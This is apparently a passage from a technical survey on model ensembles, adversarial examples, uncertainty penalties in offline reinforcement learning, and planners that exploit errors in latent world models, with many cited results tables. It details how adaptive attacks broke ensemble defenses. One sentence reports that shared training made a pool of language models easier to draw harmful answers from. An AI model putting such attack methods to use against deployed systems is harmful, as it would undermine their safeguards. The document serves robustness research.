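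Hsu and colleagues also tested sparse decision trees. They listed all the perturbations that would fool the best tree and tried them on the other trees in its Rashomon set. The trees whose predictions on ordinary data differed most from the best tree's were the most accurate under attack. They suggest that an institution could switch to such a tree after discovering an attack. Further experiments suggest that switching can still help when the attack targets several trees at once, since an input that fools many different trees may not exist.

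A planner is harder to defend against with this scheme because it starts a new search as soon as it receives a new model. Switching models would block the old adversarial plan, but the planner might then find one that exploits the new model's errors.

### Attacks on the whole ensemble

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-examined 13 published defenses, three of which were ensembles, using adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defense. A more careful version of the original attack was almost enough to break ADP. The team used the trained ensemble that Pang and colleagues had released and kept the same limit of 0.01 on the change to each pixel.

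| Attack on the ADP ensemble | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10 steps, as in the original test | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three attempts per image | 7% |
| Second attack method added | 5% |
| Second method repeated | 0% |

The original attack stopped too early. It took 10 steps, each a tenth of the limit, so it could move a pixel by at most 0.01. But it started from a random point, and a pixel that started at the wrong end of its allowed range would have needed to move by 0.02 to reach the other end. The original results contained a hint of the problem, since the attack did slightly worse with a random start than without one.

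The second method worked in the opposite direction, starting from a heavily altered image that the ensemble already misclassified and moving along the decision boundary towards the original. It found errors that the first method repeatedly missed.

The other two ensembles also failed, at a limit of 0.031. In one, each member learned its own way to split the classes into two groups, and the ensemble chose the label that best matched the members' combined answers. Its reported accuracy was 57%. Its final calculations were numerically unstable and gave attackers poor gradients. After removing those calculations, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues reduced its accuracy to below 5%. The other ensemble took a majority vote among three networks that stored their numbers with different precision. A joint search on the average of the networks' probabilities, the same basic approach Liu and colleagues had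 used on ImageNet, reduced its accuracy to 1.5%.

These ensembles always gave an answer. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues leave as an exercise whether the first of the two would be more robust if it rejected any input on which its members' answers didn't exactly match a label. Rejecting such inputs would be closer to a planner's disagreement test.

One attack broke a defense that combined a classifier with a detector. Both used the same internal features, and the attack altered each image until its features matched those of a real image from another class. Every statistic the detector computed from them then looked normal. The attack succeeded every time on CIFAR-10. World models that share one encoder might have a similar weakness.

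### Choosing a member at random

Another defense is to pick one of several models at random to answer each time, so the model under attack keeps changing. In *Ares*, Ahmed, Vaishnavi and colleagues (2022) tested this defense with a game on CIFAR-10. In each of up to 20 rounds, the defender picked one of its networks at random, and the attacker received that network's gradient and took one step. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 8/255, and won when the defender misclassified the image.

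| Defender's networks | Average rounds until the attacker won |
|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 2.2–2.4 |
| Three ordinary networks of different designs | 4.6 |
| One adversarially trained network | 8.1–8.5 |
| An ordinary and an adversarially trained network of one design | 5.5–5.8 |
| Three adversarially trained networks of different designs | 9.7 |

Variety among the networks delayed the attacker by a few rounds at most. Adding two adversarially trained networks of other designs delayed the attacker by an average of between one and two rounds, and adding an ordinary network to an adversarially trained one weakened the defense. The averages cover only the games that the attacker won, so they don't show how many images survived all 20 rounds.

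Ahmed and colleagues blame similar gradients, and report cosines of 0.83 to 0.97 between a ResNet-18 and a VGG11. Liu and colleagues measured cosines near zero on ImageNet, but the two measurements may not be comparable. Each experiment in Ares used a single image, and the paper's table labels the values as the similarity of the accumulated perturbations. Perturbations from the same game share many steps, so they can be similar even when the current gradients are not.

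The game also shows why rotating world models during planning would probably fail. Over many rounds, the search receives information from every model and comes to optimize against the whole group. Ahmed and colleagues propose training the networks for diverse gradients as a next step but did not test this.

### Gains that remained

The best evidence of lasting protection comes from ensembles that combine diversity with adversarial training. In *Learning from Peers*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared adversarially trained versions of all four methods on CIFAR-10. The middle column gives accuracy under a 20-step attack that can change each pixel by up to 0.031 (about 8/255). The last column gives accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of stronger attacks.

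| Method, with adversarial training | Clean images | 20-step attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 84.2% | 46.0% | 36.1% |
| GAL | 79.6% | 42.6% | 34.7% |
| TRS | 80.4% | 45.7% | 39.1% |
| DVERGE | 85.4% | 48.7% | 44.3% |

DVERGE did best in every column, and none of the four ensembles collapsed. But the comparison has no ensemble with adversarial training alone, so we can't tell how much of the robustness came from diversity. In Ares, a single adversarially trained ResNet-18 kept 51.6% accuracy under a 10-step attack of about the same size. Adversarial training may therefore account for most of the protection, though the networks and attacks differ.

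Pang and colleagues did make the direct comparison for ADP. At a limit of 0.02, adding ADP to adversarial training raised accuracy from 32.8% to 36.2%. This small gain is uncertain because they measured it with the same kind of 10-step attack that later proved too weak.

Li and colleagues obtained higher accuracy with a method that trains members to cooperate. When two members disagree about an image, a third learns to give more stable predictions on it. One version kept 51.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, and its 85.7% accuracy on clean images was about the same as DVERGE's. Attacks also transferred less between its members than between members of the ensembles it was compared with, so members may not need an explicit diversity penalty to resist each other's adversarial inputs.

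### Counting the inputs needed to fool a pool

Transfer rates describe how far one input spreads, but they don't show how many inputs an attacker needs to fool a whole group of models. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, introduced a measure of this in October 2026. For a pool of $M$ models, systemic adversarial robustness is

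$$\mathrm{SAR}_{1-\delta} = \frac{1}{M}\min\Big\{|V| : \Big|\bigcup_{x' \in V} C(x')\Big| \ge (1-\delta)M\Big\},$$

where $V$ is a set of altered versions of one image, all within the perturbation budget, and $C(x')$ is the set of models that $x'$ fools. With 20 models and $\delta = 0$, the value is 0.05 if one input fools them all and 1 if every model needs its own. It is also 1 if no set of inputs can fool enough of the models.

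Finding the exact minimum number of inputs is too hard in general, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues estimate it greedily. They run a joint search on all the models, remove the models it fools, and repeat on the rest until they have fooled $\tau$ models. If each search found the input that fools the most remaining models, the estimate would be at most $1 + \ln\tau$ times the true minimum, or about four times for all 20 models. Real searches aren't guaranteed to find that input, so the estimate can be too high and make a pool look more robust than it is.

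They tested three pools of 20 digit classifiers on MNIST:

- In the low-diversity pool, the networks had the same design and training data and differed only in their random starting weights.
- In the medium-diversity pool, the design was the same, but the training samples, image distortions and other training settings also varied.
- In the high-diversity pool, the designs varied too, with 16 convolutional networks of several kinds and four fully connected ones.

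With a limit of 0.05 per pixel, the high-diversity pool needed far more distinct inputs than the other two pools, and it kept an advantage at larger limits. Varying the design seems to help more than varying only the seed or the training procedure. But the other two pools contained only fully connected networks, so part of the gap may exist because convolutional networks are individually harder to fool.

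Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues then trained one ResNet-18 as a teacher, had it label 240,000 digit images, and trained all 20 members of the high-diversity pool on those labels. The number of inputs needed to fool 85% of the pool fell substantially, but the success rate of attacks on individual members hardly changed, so testing each member separately would have missed the loss of diversity. They found a similar pattern in language models, where training on text from a shared model reduced the number of distinct prompts needed to draw harmful answers from the whole pool.

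By analogy, world models with different designs could become less diverse if they all learned from the predictions of one larger model. But the measure counts any change of label, so a low value doesn't necessarily mean that the models make the same mistake.

### Proving that no input fools every member

A failed attack doesn't prove that an ensemble is safe, as the ADP result showed. Joint certification would need a proof that no input within the budget makes every member fail. This is a weaker requirement than proving each member robust, because different members may be right on different inputs.

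For linear models with two classes, such a proof is easy. With labels of $+1$ and $-1$, a perturbation $\delta$ fools all the members if

$$y\,w_k \cdot (x + \delta) \le 0 \quad \text{for every member } k.$$

Standard convex optimization can find the shortest $\delta$ that meets all these conditions, even for many members. If that $\delta$ is longer than the budget allows, no joint adversarial input exists. The exhaustive lists of perturbations that Hsu and colleagues made for small decision trees can also show this. If a second tree resists every perturbation on the first tree's list, no input fools both.

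Neural networks are much harder to check exactly. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues point out that even for a single network, an efficient attack with any guaranteed rate of success would solve the network verification problem, which is NP-hard. No known method solves such problems efficiently in every case. An exact check of an ensemble must analyze all its members together, so the calculation grows with each added member. Using a training method that gives a single network a formal guarantee against perturbations within a fixed budget, an option Ahmed and colleagues mention, takes less computation. If one member has such a guarantee for an image, no perturbation of that image within the budget can fool every member.

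These proofs rely on the correct label staying the same for every perturbation within the budget, since a slightly altered image of a dog still shows a dog. A planner changes the actions, and the correct prediction changes with them. A proof for world models would therefore also need a reliable description of what each action sequence does, which is what the world models were trained to approximate.

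## Dynamics-model ensembles in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to choose actions that earn a high total reward, called the return. Some methods first learn a dynamics model, a world model that predicts the next state from the current state and an action, and then use it to search for good behavior. Many train several dynamics models because a search through one model tends to find that model's errors. Unlike the classifier ensembles in the last section, these ensembles usually have no training term that increases the differences between members. The search runs through all the members, so it is a joint search from the start.

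### Averaging over members

PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling) plans by averaging over the predictions of an ensemble. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) trained five networks, each of which outputs a mean and a variance for the next state. Each network trains on its own sample, drawn with replacement from the same recorded transitions and equal in size to the original set. Such a sample contains about 63% of the distinct transitions, so any two networks share most of their data.

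To score an action sequence, PETS starts $P = 20$ simulated copies of the agent, called particles, in the current state. At each step, one member $b$ of the ensemble moves each particle $p$ forward:

$$s^p_{t+1} \sim f_{b(p,t)}(s^p_t, a_t), \qquad \text{score} = \sum_t \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p} r(s^p_t, a_t).$$

In one version, a particle keeps the same ensemble member for the whole action sequence, and in another it draws a new member at every step. The cross-entropy method searches for the action sequence with the highest score. The agent carries out the first action and plans again.

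A plan's score is the average of the returns that the ensemble members predict, with no penalty for disagreement. If four members predict a return of 0 and the fifth predicts 100, the plan scores about 20 and beats a plan for which all five predict 15. Averaging helps only because each member's errors count for a fifth as much.

PETS also has a protection that the ensemble doesn't provide: it retrains its networks after each trial with the new data included, so a plan that exploits a shared error soon produces evidence against that error. On half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, PETS needed an eighth as much data as a leading method without a dynamics model. When Chua and colleagues compared model types, ensembles of networks that predict a variance did best overall. But a single such network did better than an ensemble of networks that predict only one value, so much of the gain came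 from modeling noise.

### Subtracting uncertainty or ending the rollout

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset and can't correct errors by trying actions during training. Two methods from 2020, MOPO and MOReL, train a policy (a rule for choosing an action in each state) on rollouts, which are simulated runs through the learned models. Training a policy is also a search, over the policy's parameters instead of a list of actions.

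Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract an estimate $u$ of the model's error from the reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a).$$

A policy's penalized return in the model is provably a lower bound on its real return if $u$ is at least as large as the model's true error for every state and action, and $\lambda$ is large enough to convert that error into lost return. Under those conditions, the penalty for exploiting an error is at least as large as the gain.

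Nobody knows how to compute such a $u$ for a neural network, so the practical version uses

$$u(s,a) = \max_i \|\Sigma_i(s,a)\|_F,$$

where $\Sigma_i$ contains the standard deviations that member $i$ predicts for the next state. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate "lacks theoretical guarantees". Several later papers call it a measure of disagreement, but it only records how noisy the members expect the next state to be. Chua and colleagues had warned that a network's predicted variance can take arbitrary values on inputs unlike its training data, which is where the penalty matters most.

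The penalty still helped on D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets, where MOPO scored higher than MBPO, the unpenalized method it extends, on 11 of 12 datasets. In a harder test, the policy had to make a simulated four-legged "ant" run at an angle of 30 degrees, using data in which it ran straight ahead. MOPO's average return was 2,531, and MBPO's was 14.

MOReL does use disagreement. Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, trained four networks on the same data, with different starting weights and a different order of training batches. They measured the largest distance between any two predictions,

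$$\mathrm{disc}(s,a) = \max_{i,j}\|f_i(s,a) - f_j(s,a)\|_2.$$

If this exceeds a threshold, the rollout moves to an artificial state called HALT, where the agent receives a large negative reward forever.

The theory behind MOReL assumes a detector that lets a step through only if the model's error there is provably at most $\alpha$. Apart from errors about the starting state, the model can then overrate a policy by at most

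$$\frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha,$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, this allows an overestimate of 198 $R_{\max}$, although no policy can earn more than 100 $R_{\max}$. The bound is only useful for very accurate models, and a threshold on disagreement doesn't provide the required proof of accuracy.

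The experiments are stronger evidence for MOReL than the bound is. Without the HALT rule, performance on three of four simulated robots could fall quickly after a few hundred training steps. With the rule, learning was steady, and the policy's return in the pessimistic model never greatly exceeded its return in the real environment. On these tasks, the disagreement test seems to have blocked most of the errors that policy training would have exploited.

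### Shared and individual error

The models in a dynamics-model ensemble usually have the same architecture and training data, and differ only in their random seed or in how the data was resampled. *Deep Autoregressive Density Nets vs Neural Ensembles for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl, 2024) distinguishes estimation error, which comes from having too little data, from approximation error, which comes from a mismatch between the type of model and the real dynamics. Averaging models trained with different seeds can reduce some of the estimation error, but models of the same type are likely to share most of the approximation error, along with any error from gaps in their common dataset.

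Let $V(a)$ be the true value of plan $a$, meaning the return it would really earn. As in the first section, the prediction of member $k$ splits into

$$\hat V_k(a) = V(a) + s(a) + d_k(a),$$

where $s$ is the shared error and $d_k$ the individual error. Instead of averaging exactly to zero over the members, the individual errors are now independent and random, with mean zero and variance $\sigma_d^2$, so a small ensemble's average still contains some individual error. If the shared error has variance $\sigma_s^2$ across plans, the error of the average of $M$ members has variance

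$$\sigma^2 = \sigma_s^2 + \frac{\sigma_d^2}{M}.$$

Adding members reduces only the second term. The shared error remains, and the members' spread doesn't measure it. It cancels from the difference between any two members, $d_i - d_j$, so MOReL's pairwise measure can't detect it either.

### The best of 10,000 plans

A numerical example shows how much a search can gain from the shared error. Suppose a planner compares 10,000 independent plans, about as many as the planners in Tian and colleagues' tests compare to choose a single plan. The plans' true values are normally distributed with variance 1. The shared error and each member's individual error are normally distributed with variance 0.25, and all these quantities are independent. The planner picks the plan with the highest prediction, averaged across the ensemble's members.

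The largest of 10,000 standard normal draws is 3.85 on average. The predictions have variance $1 + \sigma^2$, so the best one averages $3.85\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}$. Error accounts for a fraction $\sigma^2/(1+\sigma^2)$ of this, so the planner overrates its chosen plan by

$$3.85\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}.$$

| Ensemble | Error variance of the average | Overrating of the chosen plan | True value of the chosen plan |
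|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 0.50 | 1.57 | 3.14 |
| Five models | 0.30 | 1.01 | 3.38 |
| Infinitely many models | 0.25 | 0.86 | 3.44 |
| Five models, all error individual | 0.10 | 0.37 | 3.67 |

The first four extra models reduce the overrating by 0.56, and all further models together reduce it by only 0.15. If the total error were the same but none of it were shared between models, five models would reduce the overrating to 0.37. Searching over more plans increases the overrating. With a million plans, even infinitely many models would overrate the chosen plan by about 1.09.

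In this example, the members disagree about the chosen plan no more than about a random one, because the average of their individual errors is independent of the spread when those errors are normally distributed. Penalizing disagreement would therefore only add noise to the ranking.

Real errors are unlikely to have the same variance for every plan, and the case for disagreement penalties depends on that variance differing. Both the errors that the models share and the errors specific to each model probably grow where data is scarce. A large spread between the models' predictions can then mark regions where a large shared error is likely, even though it doesn't measure that error. Real plans are also not independent, and the cross-entropy method samples more and more of them near the best ones found so far.

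The example also understates how badly a search can go wrong. Its chosen plan is overrated but still very good, and a longer search always raises the plan's true value. A search ends with a failing plan only if some plans have errors much larger than the real differences between good plans, and the example's normal errors are very unlikely to be that large.

### How well penalties track real errors

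*Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2021) tested whether uncertainty penalties are large where a model's errors are large, including on the states that a search finds. The researchers trained policies inside the learned models without a penalty and selected the five whose predicted return most exceeded their real return. They ran these policies in the models, then loaded each state and action from these runs into the real simulator and compared the model's predicted next state with the simulator's.

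The table gives the rank correlation between each penalty and the squared error. A value of 1 means the penalty ranks the errors perfectly, and 0 means it doesn't help rank them. The "new data" columns use recordings from policies other than the one that produced the training data. Half-cheetah and hopper (a one-legged jumper) are simulated robots.

| Penalty | Half-cheetah, new data | Half-cheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, new data | Hopper, exploiting policies |
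|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Ensemble variance | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Largest pairwise difference (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Largest predicted standard deviation (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Variance of the members' log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Divergence of one member from the rest | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

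The best penalty, the ensemble standard deviation, combines the noise that the members predict with their disagreement:

$$u^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i \sigma_i^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_i(\mu_i - \bar\mu)^2,$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation that member $i$ predicts, and $\bar\mu$ is the average of the means.

Correlations of 0.6 to 0.8 are good evidence that uncertainty and total error often grow together on these tasks. But on half-cheetah the correlation fell by about 0.2 when the states came from policies that exploited the model, and Lu and colleagues conclude that such errors need better penalties. The penalties usually ranked a step with one of the worst 1% of errors above an ordinary step, but their average precision in detecting these errors was at most 0.27, so most steps flagged at typical thresholds would be false positives.

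Computing the penalty from more ensemble members made it correlate more strongly with the error in some settings and less strongly in others. The penalties detected large errors more reliably than they detected distance from the training data, which suggests that the models were sometimes accurate on unfamiliar inputs. A policy can therefore leave the training data without a large penalty and still behave as predicted.

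The test probably overstates how well a penalty works during a search that includes it, because these policies gained nothing by avoiding the penalty. A penalized search tends to drop plans whose errors the penalty detects and keep those whose errors it misses, so the correlation could be lower on the plans the search returns.

### Planning as an attack on the model

In *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019) describe planning with a learned model as an adversarial attack on the planner's own model. Their first example is a simulated chemical reactor with three valves. They trained one recurrent network on about half a million steps of operation, then used 10,000 gradient steps to optimize a plan 300 time steps long. Even with this much data and only three controls, the plan changed the valve settings abruptly, the reactor's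 behavior departed far from the prediction, and the pressure exceeded its limit.

They saw a similar effect in half-cheetah after five episodes of training. As a gradient-based planner optimized its actions, the predicted return stayed high while the true return fell. The gap was smaller with the cross-entropy method. On cartpole, a simple balancing task with one control, the model was accurate enough that neither planner found errors to exploit.

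In a further test, Boney and colleagues trained three PETS ensembles on half-cheetah for 300 episodes, planning with the cross-entropy method, and then tried different planners on the trained models.

| Planner | Average real return |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy method | 10,955 |
| Cross-entropy method with familiarity penalty | 12,967 |
| Gradient-based (Adam) | Failed completely |
| Gradient-based with familiarity penalty | 12,796 |

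The unpenalized gradient planner proposed actions that drove the simulator into unstable states. Averaging over an ensemble did not prevent this, even though the same ensembles worked well with the cross-entropy method. One likely reason is that the training data included the results of plans found by the cross-entropy method, so retraining had corrected many of the errors that method finds. The gradient planner could still find errors that the cross-entropy method had never exposed.

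The familiarity penalty comes from a denoising autoencoder $g$, a network that learns to remove noise from recorded pieces of behavior. It tends to change unfamiliar pieces more than familiar ones, so the planner maximizes

$$G - \alpha\sum_\tau \|g(x_\tau) - x_\tau\|^2,$$

where $G$ is the predicted return, $x_\tau$ a short stretch of the planned states and actions, and $\alpha$ the weight of the penalty. Because this penalty doesn't depend on disagreement, it can discourage plans in regions where all the dynamics models share an error. It also discourages useful exploration. When Boney and colleagues used it throughout training, with a single network, half-cheetah learned quickly but stopped improving after about ten episodes.

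### Failures with a perfect model

A policy can also fail when it is trained in a model that makes no errors. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) replaced the learned dynamics with the real simulator and left the rest of the training method unchanged. On three datasets for walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, the scores of MOBILE, a leading penalty method, fell from between 88 and 115 to between 7 and 8, whereas they should have risen if model errors were the main problem. Half-cheetah scores changed little on two of three datasets. The result applies to all penalties based on model uncertainty, because they are all zero when the dynamics are perfect.

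The cause lies in how these methods estimate the value of actions beyond the end of a rollout. They train a value function $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the future return after action $a$ in state $s$, with the update

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s')),$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\pi$ the policy. To limit the build-up of model errors, the methods stop each rollout after a small number of steps. Some states are reachable only on the last step. Their estimated values feed into the updates for earlier states, but training never updates their own values. If one of these values is too high by chance, the policy learns to head for that state, and the overestimate spreads to the rest of the value function.

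As further evidence, Sims and colleagues report that the model's rewards on the benchmark stayed below 10 and were no larger than the true rewards. The model's rewards would have had to be around 100 million to explain the exploding value estimates. Training also failed in the same way in a simple two-dimensional world with perfect dynamics, and supplying the correct values for 0.4% of states fixed it.

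Sims and colleagues argue that uncertainty penalties help on D4RL largely by accident. Edge-of-reach states tend to lie far from the data, where the ensemble's uncertainty is also higher, so the penalty discourages the policy from going there. This makes the benchmark scores of MOPO and similar methods weaker evidence that ensembles detect model errors. Sims and colleagues note that models for these benchmarks are unusually accurate, and that model errors and the edge-of-reach problem may occur together elsewhere.

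The finding doesn't explain the failures that Boney and colleagues saw, because their planners added up predicted rewards over a fixed number of steps and used no value function. It also doesn't undermine the correlations that Lu and colleagues found, since those are based on comparing predicted next states with real ones. But a failed plan alone doesn't identify the cause, and *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) also separates failures due to the model from failures due to the search.

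### Ensemble penalties since 2025

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, dropped the penalty altogether. Their method, NEUBAY, draws a model from the ensemble for each rollout and trains a policy with memory, which can adapt to whichever model it meets. It uses disagreement only to decide when to end a rollout. With rollouts of $H$ steps, the target for the value function is

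$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j r_{j+1} + \gamma^H Q,$$

so longer rollouts give less weight to the value estimate at the end. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that weight is 0.95 after 5 steps, 0.53 after 64 and less than 0.01 after 512.

NEUBAY often used rollouts of 64 to 512 steps. Across 33 datasets, it performed about as well as the leading methods that penalize uncertainty and set new records on seven. Versions with short rollouts failed because they severely overestimated values, which fits the explanation of Sims and colleagues. The result suggests a penalty isn't always necessary, but NEUBAY still relies on disagreement to stop rollouts before model errors grow too large.

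Ni and colleagues also give an example in which an ensemble disagrees more where data is missing, as intended, but penalizing that disagreement still does harm. An agent had to choose between two slot machines, and its data covered only the first. The ensemble disagreed roughly ten times as much about the second machine's payout as about the first's. With a large enough penalty, the agent always chose the first machine, even when the second was better. Ni and colleagues' own agent briefly tried the second machine and then settled on the better of the two.

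Benechehab and colleagues also questioned the need for an ensemble. Within MOPO, they obtained better scores on D4RL with a single model that predicts the parts of the next state one at a time, each conditioned on the earlier ones, and they used the model's own predicted variance as the penalty. This is further evidence that a penalty can raise benchmark scores without measuring disagreement between models.

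Ensemble penalties are still common. *MOBODY* (2025), which learns from data with different dynamics, trains seven models and subtracts a MOPO-style penalty. *UNIQ* (2026) describes ensemble spread as a reliable proxy for uncertainty in regions unseen during training. However, *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) notes that inaccurate uncertainty estimates often make policies perform and generalize worse.

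Nguyen and Wellman (2026), in *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea to a bargaining game in which two players divide a pool of items. They penalized the largest difference between the ensemble members' reward predictions, both for a player's own strategy and for the ways an opponent might respond to it. Compared with the alternatives they tested, their method tended to find strategies that left players with less to gain by switching.

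Their penalty relies on the usual assumption that models disagree where the data gives little information. This assumption fails if the members extrapolate in the same wrong way. In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) report a case in which a slippery floor more than doubled a latent world model's errors while disagreement fell.

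## Latent world models whose plans get worse with longer search

The planners in the last section mostly searched models that predict measured quantities, such as a robot's joint angles. Many recent planners instead search latent world models, which predict an encoding of the camera image. In November 2026, Tian and colleagues measured how often such a search finds a plan that works and then replaces it with one that fails.

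### Running the plan after every round

They tested published versions of three world models. The first, introduced in *DINO-WM* (2024), encodes images with DINOv2, a frozen vision network, and learns only to predict how the encoding changes. The second, LeWM (LeWorldModel, by Maes and colleagues), learns its encoder and predictor together. The third, JEPA-WM, comes from *What drives success in physical planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* (2025), which compared encoders, predictors and planners and combined the choices that worked best.

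In Wall and TwoRoom, an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms. In Cube, a robot arm has to move a cube, and in PushT, an agent has to push a T-shaped block into position. The other two tasks are PointMaze, where an agent has to navigate a maze, and Reacher, where a jointed arm has to reach a target. Each plan has 25 actions, and the models predict one latent state for every five actions.

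One planner was the cross-entropy method. The other was model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which also samples action sequences but averages them with weights that shrink as the predicted cost grows.

Benchmarks usually score an agent that replans as it goes, which can hide a bad plan because the next plan may correct it. Tian and colleagues ran a single search and, after each of its 30 rounds, carried out the current plan in the simulator from the original starting point. They define the adversarial rate as

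$$\frac{\text{problems that some round solves but the final plan fails}}{\text{problems that some round solves}}.$$

A plan that works by luck in one round also counts as a solution, so the rate can be above zero without a steady decline. The success rate after each round is clearer evidence.

### More search, fewer solved problems

On Wall, with DINO-WM and the cross-entropy method, the plan's success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds of search, then fell to 39% after 30 rounds and 28% after 60. The predicted cost kept falling through round 30, but the true cost, which is the same distance computed from the resulting simulator image, rose after round 11.

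The search found a working plan in at least one round for 122 of the 148 problems, but its final plans solved only 58. Tian and colleagues could compare the working plan with the failing one on 61 of the problems where the search lost a working plan. The model predicted a lower cost for the failing plan every time, so the error was in the model's ranking of the plans, not in the search.

They also executed 50 candidates from a single round. At round 10, on average 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs. At round 20, only 44% did, so model error accounted for more than half of a candidate's apparent advantage. The share probably fell because the candidates become more alike as the search narrows, which makes their real differences smaller relative to the errors.

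*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a world model exploitable if it ranks one policy strictly above another when the true order is the reverse. It proves that exploitability is essentially unavoidable when the set of policies is large. An ensemble's average prediction is also an imperfect world model, so the result presumably applies to it too.

The decline was much smaller on two other tasks with LeWM, from 68% to 64% on Cube and from 80% to 77% on TwoRoom. The table gives the adversarial rates for all thirteen combinations that Tian and colleagues tested.

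| Task | World model | Planner | Adversarial rate | Solved problems that the final plan fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | DINO-WM | MPPI | 68% | 75 of 111 |
| Wall | DINO-WM | Cross-entropy | 52% | 64 of 122 |
| Reacher | LeWM | Cross-entropy | 47% | 64 of 137 |
| Wall | JEPA-WM | MPPI | 32% | 35 of 110 |
| Cube | LeWM | MPPI | 17% | 25 of 151 |
| Cube | LeWM | Cross-entropy | 16% | 25 of 152 |
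| Wall | JEPA-WM | Cross-entropy | 14% | 15 of 104 |
| PushT | LeWM | Cross-entropy | 8% | 15 of 178 |
| TwoRoom | LeWM | Cross-entropy | 7% | 12 of 165 |
| TwoRoom | LeWM | MPPI | 7% | 13 of 185 |
| PushT | JEPA-WM | Cross-entropy | 6% | 3 of 48 |
| PushT | DINO-WM | Cross-entropy | 0% | 0 of 46 |
| PointMaze | DINO-WM | Cross-entropy | 0% | 0 of 50 |

DINO-WM has both the highest and the lowest rates, so the risk depends at least as much on the task as on the model. The two rates of zero come from about 50 problems each, so the true rates could be as high as about 6%.

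Some of the failing plans used larger actions than any in the training data. Limiting actions to the range in that data lowered the adversarial rate on Wall from 52% to 37%. On Cube, where only 3% of the actions had been out of range, the rate stayed at 16%. There, the search combined in-range actions into sequences that the model mispredicted.

### Scores that fail to detect bad plans

Tian and colleagues tested whether scores of how unusual a plan's predicted future looks can be used to reject adversarial plans. They used problems that the search had already solved, where each later plan either still worked or had turned adversarial. They measured each score by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random failing plan as more suspicious than a random working one. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

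| Score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance from the predicted end state to the nearest training example | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of several other novelty scores | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Largest planned action | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Share of actions outside the training range | 0.63 | 0.56 |

The first three scores use only the model's prediction, which the search has already pushed towards the goal. On Wall, all but one of the adversarial plans had a predicted end state as close to the training data as a real image would be. Nothing in these end states distinguished them from correct predictions of reaching the goal.

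### Positions that move at half the rate

Tian and colleagues traced the errors on Wall to a fault in the training data. For each unit of action, the agent moves two units in the recorded images but only one unit in the stored positions. DINO-WM learned both rates, so it predicts that the agent's position will change by half as much as it really does. Its validation loss looked normal. If a planner uses the predicted position to choose actions that should move the agent 20 units, the agent travels 40. The adversarial plans exploited this error with actions that were too large.

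Fine-tuning the model on positions corrected with the simulator raised the final plan's success rate from 39% to 82% and cut the adversarial rate from 52% to 5%. Reading the correct positions from the images worked about as well, with 85% success and a 3% adversarial rate. The fine-tuning was also repeated with the original labels on 50 problems, to check that the extra training wasn't responsible for the gains. Success reached only 42%, against 84% with corrected labels.

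This is strong evidence of the cause on Wall, but it doesn't explain the rates of 16% on Cube and 47% on Reacher with LeWM. A careful search for bad labels may not remove adversarial plans elsewhere.

### Reading the actions back

A plan offers a check that an adversarial image doesn't, because the planned actions should match the movement that the model predicts. Tian and colleagues built their round-trip check on this idea:

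1. Train a small network $g$ on recorded data to estimate, from the latent states before and after a block of five actions, the sum of those actions.
2. During planning, let the world model predict the latent states for each candidate plan as usual.
3. Apply $g$ to each pair of consecutive predicted states and compare its estimate with the planned sum.
4. Add the mismatch to the candidate's predicted cost.

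With $s(a_t)$ for the sum of the actions in block $t$ and $H$ for the number of blocks, the mismatch and the new cost are

$$r = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t}\|g(\hat z_t, \hat z_{t+1}) - s(a_t)\|^2, \qquad C_{\text{new}} = C + \beta\, r\,\frac{\sigma_C}{\sigma_r}.$$

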